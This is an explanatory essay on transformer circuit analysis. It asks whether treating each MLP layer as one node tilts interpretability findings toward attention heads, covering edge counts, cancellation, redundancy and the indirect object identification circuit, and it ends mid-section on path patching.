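# Whether whole-layer MLP nodes bias transformer circuit analyses toward attention

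## What is a circuit graph, and why are MLP layers usually left whole?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow each step. Much of their work on language models is circuit analysis. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, treats the model as a graph of connected parts, called nodes, and looks for the small subgraph, called a circuit, that produces the behaviour. The granularity of the analysis is how finely the researcher divides the model into nodes.

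Most of today's language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Circuit analyses commonly split each attention layer into a dozen or more nodes but treat each MLP layer as a single node, although it has thousands of units and about twice as many parameters as an attention layer. Whether this makes attention look more important than it is depends on what the two kinds of layer do and how researchers find circuits.

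### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. From then on it keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, in the vocabulary of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through a linear projection and add their results back, and at the end a last matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token that might come next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the model in two lines, which simplify to:

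$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}(x_{\text{pre}})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The notation already divides the two kinds of layer unevenly, because the attention line sums over heads $h$ and the MLP line has a single term.

An attention head moves information between positions. It has two separable jobs: choosing which positions to read, and transforming what it reads there. For the token at position $i$, the head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, then adds up what it finds in proportion to those weights:

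$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an attention head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream at "to", which raises the logit of "Mary".

An MLP layer works on each position alone. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output as a sum over those neurons:

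$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, which determine the pattern it responds to; $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the stream when it is active; $f$ is the nonlinearity; and $b$ is a constant. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that most activated each one. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the top layer, for instance, responded to text about television shows. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so the layer's output usually combines contributions from hundreds of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token is not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

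### How researchers find and test a circuit

The search starts from pairs of nearly identical prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. The sentence about Mary and John is the standard example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that even small models do well. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrupt it by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions. The researcher also needs a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI this is the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which is large on the clean prompt and near zero on the corrupted one.

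Researchers then intervene on a node. In ablation, or knockout, they replace its activation with something uninformative and record how much the measure changes. The replacement can be zero, the node's average over a dataset, or its value on the corrupted prompt. "Activation patching" usually refers to the last of these, though some researchers use the name for all three. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer corrupted values and cite the concern that zeros and averages put the model into states that no real input would produce. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes a narrower variant, path patching, as intervening on only one specific path and leaving the rest of the network untouched.

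Patching is slow, because each measurement takes another run of the model. Attribution patching replaces the measurement with an estimate from gradients. For an edge $e$ (a connection between two nodes), Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, define the attribution score as

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

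This is the change in the edge's activation times the sensitivity of the measure $L$ to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model, but the scores are less accurate than those from patching. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects on one task and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice the real effect. The gradient at the clean prompt can be zero even where patching would change the output a good deal. Hanna and colleagues address this source of error by averaging the gradient over several points (five are enough in practice) between the corrupted and the clean input.

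Scores only nominate a circuit. The test of it is faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit, and checks how much of the behaviour survives:

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the full model's performance on clean prompts, and $b'$ is its performance on corrupted ones. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. A score can exceed 1 because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. Scores can also depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application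 Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing that method reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

### One node per head, one node per MLP layer

Hanna and colleagues define the nodes of a circuit graph as the model's attention heads and MLPs, "though other levels of granularity, e.g., neurons, are possible". Most of the field does the same. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, this gives 144 head nodes (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP nodes, each representing all 3,072 neurons in its layer. Every node adds to the same residual stream, so every node connects to all later ones, which makes 32,491 edges. That total matches the count exactly if each head has three separate inputs, with the query and key inputs determining where the head reads from and the value input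 providing the content it copies. Of these edges, 31,320 then end at a head, 1,014 at an MLP and 157 at the output.

Researchers divide the model this way partly because an attention layer splits into heads without any approximation. Engineers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. A researcher can therefore remove one head without changing what the other heads in the layer contribute.

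But the formula of Geva and colleagues splits an MLP layer in a similar way. It divides the second MLP matrix into one vector per neuron, and the layer's output is exactly the sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant. The architecture therefore doesn't force anyone to keep an MLP layer whole, but neurons are much smaller pieces than attention heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each attention layer and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, with no natural unit between a single neuron and the whole MLP layer.

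Splitting MLP layers into neurons greatly enlarges the graph, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small would have about 620 million connections between neurons in different layers, compared with 32,491 edges in the usual graph. That is impractical for any method that needs a separate run of the model for each edge. It is less of a problem for attribution patching, at least if the researcher scores nodes rather than edges, since the number of passes stays the same and the model has only about 37,000 neurons to score.

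Another reason is that only attention moves information between positions. If the answer depends on a name that appeared ten tokens ago, some head must have carried it forward, so any complete circuit for such a task contains heads. This is a good reason to study heads closely, but a weak reason to treat each MLP layer as a single node.

The most serious reason is that single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that some neurons match interpretable features, but most respond to apparently unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. A circuit that lists several hundred neurons, each active for half a dozen unconnected reasons, may be accurate but explain very little. The evidence is more mixed than the convention of leaving MLP layers whole suggests. Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns in every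 neuron they examined, although the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron hints at polysemanticity. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that neurons are nearly as interpretable as the learned features meant to replace them. The difficulty of interpreting neurons is therefore still a reason for caution, but a weaker one than it was in 2021.

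### From attention-only models to present tools

The convention of leaving MLP layers whole goes back to a study by Elhage and colleagues of attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They left out MLPs because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", and they called the omission a major weakness. MLPs were harder to analyse partly because they are nonlinear. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head is a linear map, so one can calculate an input token's effect on an output logit by multiplying matrices along the path between them. This doesn't work when the path passes through an MLP. The researchers also struggled to label the neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that responded to clusters of short phrases.

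For attention heads, by contrast, the approach quickly produced results. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They also noted that the MLP layers they left out hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many heads interact with MLPs, they added, one can understand less than the remaining third of a model from attention alone.

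Researchers then applied the method to full models. The most famous result is a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, usually described as having 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues summarised the common workflow in three steps: choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric; choose the granularity; and patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. For the second step, they listed heads with MLP layers, or individual neurons, as options. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching. Working backwards from the output, it tests each node's incoming edges in turn by giving each edge its corrupted value, and removes the edge if the model's output distribution shifts by less than a threshold. On the greater-than task (completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual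 work had found. ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer, and its results are sensitive to the threshold and the metric.

Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching uses the same graph, computes an attribution score for each edge and keeps the highest-scoring edges. On two of three tasks, it matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did, with a fraction of the compute. By this point the granularity no longer looked like a decision, and Syed and colleagues define it in a parenthesis, where heads and MLPs are "collectively called nodes".

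*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) goes further and leaves MLPs out of its circuits. Its method, contextual decomposition, splits a head's activation into a relevant part (its departure from the head's average) and an irrelevant part (the average itself). It carries both parts forward through the model by algebraic rules and measures how large the relevant part is when it reaches the target. This cuts the search from hours to seconds. The method could in principle handle MLPs, but Hsu and colleagues report circuits made only of heads "to be comparable to prior work" and name MLPs as a direction for later research. Their baseline for faithfulness is a model with all heads ablated, so the MLPs stay in place whatever the circuit contains.

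Comparability probably explains much of why the convention of leaving MLP layers whole has lasted. Developers judge a new method by whether it recovers previously found circuits, and the best-known of these is a list of attention heads. One of the three usual test tasks, completing Python docstrings, comes from a four-layer model that has no MLPs. In November 2026, *Beyond Patching* (2026) still evaluated a new discovery method by ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and counting how many of the 26 known IOI heads ranked at the top.

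Current reference works and tools mostly use the same division. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), describes nodes as "typically submodules or attention heads", and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives heads and MLP layers as its examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports its circuits as counts of heads and MLP blocks and examines neurons in a separate analysis of the MLPs alone. CircuitKIT, a software library from Seth and colleagues (2026), gives each head and each MLP layer one score at its node level. It also offers a neuron level for most of its main methods, but not for ACDC.

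Some researchers have abandoned the convention of treating each MLP layer as a single node. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses whole attention heads and single MLP neurons as components, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies heads and neurons separately before tracing how they connect. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) challenges the convention directly, arguing that meaningful computation often happens at a finer level than heads and MLP blocks.

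### Learned features as a third option

Between the whole layer and the single neuron there is now another kind of node. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, shared across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a vector $x$ of the model's activations while keeping few of its own hidden units active. If $z(x)$ stands for the activations of those hidden units and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, training minimises

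$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The second term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each hidden unit is a candidate feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found these features easier to interpret than directions from alternative methods.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, and leaves open how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder takes the layer's place. It has the same wide and sparse design, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. With $\text{TC}(x)$ for the transcoder's output, Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise

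$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The circuit graph can then represent an MLP layer by the few features active on a given prompt. This decomposition is approximate, unlike the sum over neurons, and the graph omits whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

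## How could whole-layer MLP nodes tilt an explanation toward attention?

A researcher who calls a circuit "mostly attention" could mean that heads make up most of its nodes or edges (membership). The researcher could also mean that heads produce most of the effect, so ablating them impairs the behaviour more than ablating the MLPs does (causal share). Or the researcher could mean that most of the written explanation of how the model does the task describes heads (explanatory content).

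One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. For example, a circuit in GPT-2 small might contain 20 heads and all 12 MLP layers. Heads would make up 63% of its nodes, so attention would dominate by membership, even though the circuit contains every MLP layer and only about one in seven heads. Ablating the MLPs might still do more damage than ablating the heads. The published description might also describe a role for each of the 20 heads and cover the MLPs in one sentence.

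Causal share is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on what the researcher puts in place of the ablated activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports ablating each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers on the IOI task in six ways. The ranking of nodes under corrupted-prompt values had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking under zero ablation, 0.825 with the ranking under average values, and 0.907 with the ranking under a constant optimised to do as little damage as possible. So a claim that heads matter more than MLPs is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation method.

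### What the counts alone produce

GPT-2 small represents each token position by a vector of 768 numbers. An attention layer has four 768 × 768 weight matrices (query, key, value and output), or about 2.36 million weights. An MLP layer has one 768 × 3,072 matrix and one 3,072 × 768 matrix, or about 4.72 million weights, which is two thirds of the weights in each transformer block. An attention head is one twelfth of an attention layer and has 196,608 weights. A whole-layer MLP node has 24 times as many.

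How much of the model is attention depends heavily on the unit one counts:

| Unit | Attention | MLP | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 144 | 12 | 92% |
| Weights, excluding embeddings and biases | 28.3 million | 56.6 million | 33% |
| Head channels (64 per head) and MLP neurons | 9,216 | 36,864 | 20% |
| Heads and single MLP neurons | 144 | 36,864 | 0.4% |

The edges are about as lopsided as the nodes in the first row. A head in layer $\ell$ can read from the model's input and from the 13 nodes (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer. That makes $1 + 13(\ell - 1)$ sources. With three inputs for each of the layer's 12 heads, every source gives 36 edges into the layer. Over all 12 layers, the edges that end at a head number

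$$36 \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \bigl[1 + 13(\ell-1)\bigr] = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$$

An MLP has one input, and it also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer, which run before it. It has $13\ell$ sources, which gives

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} 13\ell = 13 \times 78 = 1{,}014$$

The output reads from the input and all 156 nodes, which adds 157 edges and brings the total to 32,491. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* groups the edges differently but gets the same total, and counts 28,512 edges that run from one head to another.

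In total, 3,402 edges, or 10.5% of the graph, touch an MLP at either end. Of these, 1,014 end at an MLP, 2,376 run from an MLP to a later head (66 pairs of an MLP and a later attention layer, times 36 head inputs per layer), and 12 run from an MLP to the output. If each head had a single input, the graph would have 11,611 edges and 15.7% of them would touch an MLP, so splitting queries, keys and values causes part of the imbalance.

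These numbers matter most for deciding which components belong to a circuit. If someone picked edges at random, about nine in ten would involve no MLP. A random circuit of 68 edges, the size of the one ACDC found for the greater-than task, would contain about seven that did. A discovery method that picked edges no better than chance should therefore still produce a circuit whose edges run mostly between heads. The imbalance also grows with model size. By the formulas in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a standard transformer of width $M$ with $N$ layers has $MN/64$ heads and $4MN$ neurons, but only $N$ MLP layers. GPT-2 XL, with a width of 1,600 and 48 layers, has 25 heads for each MLP node, so 96% of these nodes are attention heads, although its weights divide between attention and MLPs in the same proportion as in smaller models.

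Node counts can't distort causal share in the same way, because ablating an MLP has the same effect on the output whether the graph divides the neighbouring attention layer into 12 nodes or leaves it whole. If anything, splitting the inputs of heads favours MLPs when a method keeps the highest-scoring edges. An earlier node's effect on a head is spread over three edges (query, key and value), each usually smaller than the whole effect, while its effect on an MLP stays in one edge.

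Whole-layer MLP nodes influence the content of explanations less directly. If researchers describe each node in a graph with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, they will write 144 descriptions of heads and 12 of MLPs. In the extreme case, the graph has no MLPs at all. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a graph of GPT-2's 144 heads alone, with the same 28,512 candidate edges between heads, of which 1,051 passed a statistical test. The graph contains a good deal of real structure, though it leaves out whatever MLPs do to the information between one head and the next. In all ten runs, one community of 30 heads included all five induction heads and two of the three heads that copy the right name in IOI. The graph is a fair map of how heads communicate, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation they do.

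### Effects that cancel inside a layer

Cancellation is a better candidate for real bias. Positive and negative attribution scores within an MLP layer can offset each other when summed, which can remove an active layer from the circuit entirely.

Write the layer's output once more as a sum over its neurons, $y = \sum_i n_i v_i + b$, with $n_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$. The attribution score of the whole layer is then

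$$S_{\text{layer}} = (y_{\text{corr}} - y_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \sum_i (n_i^{\text{corr}} - n_i^{\text{clean}})\, v_i^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

The constant $b$ disappears in the subtraction. A neuron affects $L$ only through the layer's output, so by the chain rule $v_i^{\top}\, \partial L / \partial y$ equals $\partial L / \partial n_i$. Each term in the sum is then the attribution score $s_i$ of one neuron:

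$$S_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i s_i$$

Nanda points out that the same holds for an attention layer and its heads, and for a head and the elements of its output. It holds only for parts of the same layer, because a part in layer 7 can change what a part in layer 8 does.

An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' signed scores, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose four neurons in a layer respond to the difference between the prompts, with scores of +3, −2.5, +0.2 and −0.3. The layer's score is 0.4. If the threshold for entering the circuit is 0.5, the layer is left out, although the absolute effects of its neurons total 6.0. A search over single neurons with the same threshold would have kept two of them. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, but this doesn't prevent the cancellation because they take the absolute value after the sum.

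I think 0.4 is the right answer for the layer's causal share, if "share" means the layer's net effect. To a first approximation, replacing the whole layer's activation changes the output by only 0.4, and that is how much the model would lose without this layer's response to the prompt. The total of 6.0 is not a safe alternative, because the sum of absolute effects can grow but never shrink as the layer is divided more finely, for example by token position.

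The other two claims still fail despite the objection. The circuit now omits a layer containing two of the most responsive neurons in the model, one of which pushes the output toward the right answer while the other pushes it away. A faithfulness test won't reveal the omission, because corrupting this layer barely lowers performance. Since the layer isn't in the circuit, nobody has a reason to describe it.

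Graphs built from edges offer some protection against missing a layer whose neurons cancel. A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so a layer with a score of nearly zero can still have a strong positive edge to one later head and a strong negative edge to another. An edge-based search would keep both edges. It misses the layer only if the neurons cancel along each edge separately. Coarse-to-fine searches lack this protection. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes one that patches nodes in blocks and then opens the blocks with the largest effects first. A block whose members cancel would be among the last opened.

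Kramár and colleagues also document a different kind of cancellation, which affects single neurons. A neuron can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can nearly cancel. A small error in the gradient estimate can then make a neuron with a real effect appear to have almost none. Of the three worst misses that their correction repaired, two were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. Replacing the MLP layer with its neurons therefore removes one source of cancellation but not this one.

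Cancellation also occurs within attention heads. A head in GPT-2 small writes through 64 channels, and their signed scores add in the same way. An MLP layer has 48 times as many parts. Suppose, for illustration, that all parts have scores of similar size with independent random signs. The net score of $n$ parts is then roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the sum of their absolute scores, which is 2% for an MLP layer and 12.5% for a head. The MLP layer would lose a larger share to cancellation, but its net score would still be about seven times the head's because it has so many more parts. For cancellation to put a whole MLP layer below the heads, its neurons would have to offset one another more precisely than chance would predict.

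*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured cancellation across token positions for IOI in GPT-2 small. The study ranked edges twice, once by summing scores over positions and then taking absolute values, and once by taking absolute values before summing. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made by the same method from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%. This shows that cancellation is common enough to reorder the edges of a real circuit, in a kind of graph where 96% of the edges end at a head. However, the result covers cancellation across positions, so it doesn't measure how much is lost when neurons cancel inside an MLP layer.

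### MLPs that can stand in for each other

Suppose that the MLPs in layers 5 and 8 each add one unit of the same signal to the residual stream, and that a later component needs only one unit to do its job. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two contributions, and let the logit difference be

$$D = 4 \min(1,\, a + b)$$

Ablating an MLP sets its contribution to zero.

| Layer 5 MLP | Layer 8 MLP | Logit difference |
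|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 4 |
| ablated | intact | 4 |
| intact | ablated | 4 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 |

Ablating both MLPs destroys the behaviour, but ablating either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who ablates one at a time might conclude that the behaviour doesn't need MLPs. Attribution scores based on gradients at the clean prompt are also zero for both MLPs, because with $a + b = 2$, a small change in either contribution leaves $D$ at 4. Averaging the gradient along the path from the corrupted to the clean input, as Hanna and colleagues do, would help. If both contributions rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each MLP gets a score of magnitude 2.

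In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate and argue that a method that corrupts parts of a clean run can't recover the whole gate. A greedy search such as ACDC removes the first source it tests, because doing so doesn't change the output, and keeps the second, because the output now depends on it. In the toy case, its circuit would contain only one of the two MLPs, and which one would depend on the order of testing.

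The reverse procedure starts from the corrupted prompt and restores clean activations one at a time. It finds both MLPs, because restoring either one brings the logit difference back to 4, but it misses components that work only in combination. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both procedures on GPT-2 small, for IOI and two other tasks, and merged the results. Removing a merged circuit hurt performance more than removing a standard circuit with the same number of edges, which suggests that the standard circuits had omitted working alternatives. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness score does not reveal that a redundant component is missing.

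In the toy case, the MLPs' causal share is not well defined, because it depends on the method. Summing the effects of single ablations attributes 0% of the behaviour to them, and summing the effects of single restorations attributes 200%. Only ablating both together gives the sensible figure of 100%, and researchers may not think to run that test. A small model with 12 MLP layers has just 66 pairs, so testing them all takes little compute.

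Redundancy is weaker evidence that whole-layer nodes favour attention than it first appears. If two neurons in the same MLP layer carry the same signal, ablating the whole layer removes both copies and reveals the effect, which ablating one neuron at a time would miss. But two interchangeable heads in one attention layer are separate nodes, so ablating either one alone reveals nothing. All else equal, using single heads and whole MLP layers as nodes therefore makes redundancy more likely to hide heads than MLPs. Redundancy biases the circuit toward attention only if MLPs duplicate one another across layers more than heads do.

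There is good evidence that heads duplicate one another. Nanda notes that the IOI circuit has several heads for each job, and that when one of the heads that copy the right name is ablated, backup heads in later layers take over. GPT-2's training may have encouraged this, since it probably included attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero. Researchers know about the backup heads because they examined heads individually and followed up on what they saw. They have much less to follow up when an MLP layer has no effect if ablated alone and its 3,072 neurons have no individual labels. Redundancy could therefore tilt the content of an explanation toward attention, even if it has the opposite effect on which nodes are included in the circuit.

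### Layers that are always in the circuit

A node enters or leaves a circuit as a unit, so an MLP layer stays if any of its neurons matters enough. If each of a layer's 3,072 neurons had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being needed for a task, the layer would contain at least one needed neuron 95% of the time. With the same odds per channel, an attention head with 64 channels would contain at least one needed channel 6% of the time.

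The independence assumption is artificial, but real circuits show the same pattern. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports that two edge-based methods kept all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP layers on each of three tasks, although most of the neurons in those layers were dispensable. (The comparison counts a node as kept if it has even one connected edge left, which makes nodes even easier to keep.) Because these circuits include every MLP node but leave out many heads, their membership favors MLPs over attention.

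A node that appears in every circuit can't help distinguish one task from another. IOI and greater-than have little in common, but if both circuits contain MLPs 0 to 11, a reader learns nothing from the list of MLPs about how the model does either task. The lists of heads do differ, so a researcher who wants to explain what is special about a task will naturally write about the heads. The resulting explanation centres on attention, even though the circuit includes every MLP in the model.

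Including or excluding an MLP layer as a whole also obscures how much each of its neurons contributes to the effect. Ablating the layer replaces the activations of the neurons that contribute to the task along with thousands that don't, and the result is a single number that combines their effects. That number may accurately measure the layer's contribution, but it doesn't identify the computation the layer performs.

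The standard benchmark gives researchers no incentive to look inside an MLP layer, because at the granularity that Mueller and colleagues use, a method that found exactly the right neurons in layer 5 would earn no extra credit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the benchmark's components are much larger than those in the paper's own tests of finer circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark with three finer divisions, one of which combines single MLP neurons with whole attention heads at each token position.

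Whole-layer nodes are not the only reason explanations leave out MLPs. Heads are also easier to interpret, because a person can look at a head's attention pattern, and "this head attends to the earlier name" already explains part of what the head does. Neurons rarely have anything comparable. If interpretable features are spread over very many neurons, as Dunefsky and colleagues observe, splitting the MLP nodes would lengthen the list of components without explaining much more. Showing that whole-layer nodes caused the omission would require a case where dividing the nodes changed the explanation.

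Earlier conclusions also influence which components people examine next. In their main comparison on single prompts, Kramár and colleagues tested attention nodes on IOI, which they describe as a task "predominantly involving attention heads", and MLP neurons on recalling which country a city is in. That was a reasonable choice for testing an estimation method, but if everyone makes it, neurons go unexamined on the tasks that researchers already attribute to attention.

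### When whole layers look too important

Summing neuron scores can also inflate an MLP layer's score. If each of a layer's 3,072 neurons scores +0.001, the layer scores about 3.07. In a graph with whole-layer nodes, it would outrank every attention head if the strongest head scored 2. A graph of single neurons with a threshold of 0.5 would leave the layer out entirely, because each neuron's score is far below the threshold.

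The causal claim is again defensible, because ablating the layer would change the output by about 3.07, to a first approximation. But this doesn't show that the layer contains a compact mechanism for the task. Its neurons might each shift slightly in the same direction because the corrupted prompt contains an unusual word. Here whole-layer nodes overstate the MLP's membership in the circuit relative to a neuron-level graph, and might lead researchers to look for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

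Haklay and colleagues found the corresponding effect across positions, where summing favours edges with small effects in many places over edges with one large effect. When they compared the summed ranking with one based on each edge's largest effect at any position, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% between samples of the data. The 17.5% is close to the 17.1% they measured for cancellation. Neither distortion is clearly larger in the one setting where both have comparable measurements, which is a reason not to assume that coarse nodes always bias an explanation against MLPs.

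The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small may be an example. Nanda thinks that it largely extends the token embedding, the vector that initially represents each word, and that later layers use its output rather than the embedding itself. If so, corrupting this layer at a position amounts to changing the word there for much of the model. That would strongly affect almost any task that depends on the word, regardless of what the layer contributes to the task's own computation.

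In Nanda's IOI experiments, the gradient estimates from attribution patching matched true patching effects well for heads and for the other layers' outputs, but badly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. The estimates assume a small change, and these patches replace a large part of the stream. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching over gradient estimates for whole layers. These errors could push an MLP's score up or down. Gradient estimates can also be wrong for attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient with respect to its queries and keys is close to zero, and Kramár and colleagues found that this caused many important attention nodes to score too low.

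They also reported results for neurons and attention nodes separately instead of ranking them together, because they expected the two to have effects of different sizes. A ranking that mixes single heads with whole MLP layers compares units that differ even more in size. Without some correction for size, the order partly reflects how the researcher divided the model.

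## What part did MLPs play in the original indirect object identification circuit?

The best-known circuit in the field contains no MLPs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. In their main experiments they "do not intervene on MLPs, layer norms, or embedding matrices", so no MLP could enter the circuit, however much it mattered. Low scores, cancellation and unequal node sizes therefore can't explain the omission. The relevant question here is what the MLPs were doing while the researchers measured the heads.

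### Twenty-six heads and a three-step algorithm

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

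The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
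| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

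The evidence is strongest for the final copying step. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, applied a name mover's value and output matrices to it, and converted the result into logits. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The calculation skips every MLP after the first, so these heads can copy names without using later MLPs.

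### What path patching counts as a direct effect

To find the other heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Ordinary patching is too blunt for this, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads from it. Path patching isolates one link. Testing whether head 7.9 affects the query of head 9.9, for example, takes four steps:

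1. The researcher runs the model on an IOI prompt and on a prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, and saves all the activations.
2. The researcher runs the IOI prompt again, but gives head 7.9 its output from the three-name prompt and holds every other head at its saved IOI output.
3. The MLPs and layer norms recompute their outputs from whatever now reaches them, and the researcher records the query that head 9.9 would form.
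4. The researcher runs the IOI prompt a last time with that query in place and the rest of the model running normally. The change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures the link.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through a third head, but nothing blocks a route through an MLP. Leaving layer norms aside, the change that arrives at the receiving head is

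$$\Delta x = \Delta h + \sum_{m} \bigl[\text{MLP}_m(x_m + \Delta x_m) - \text{MLP}_m(x_m)\bigr]$$

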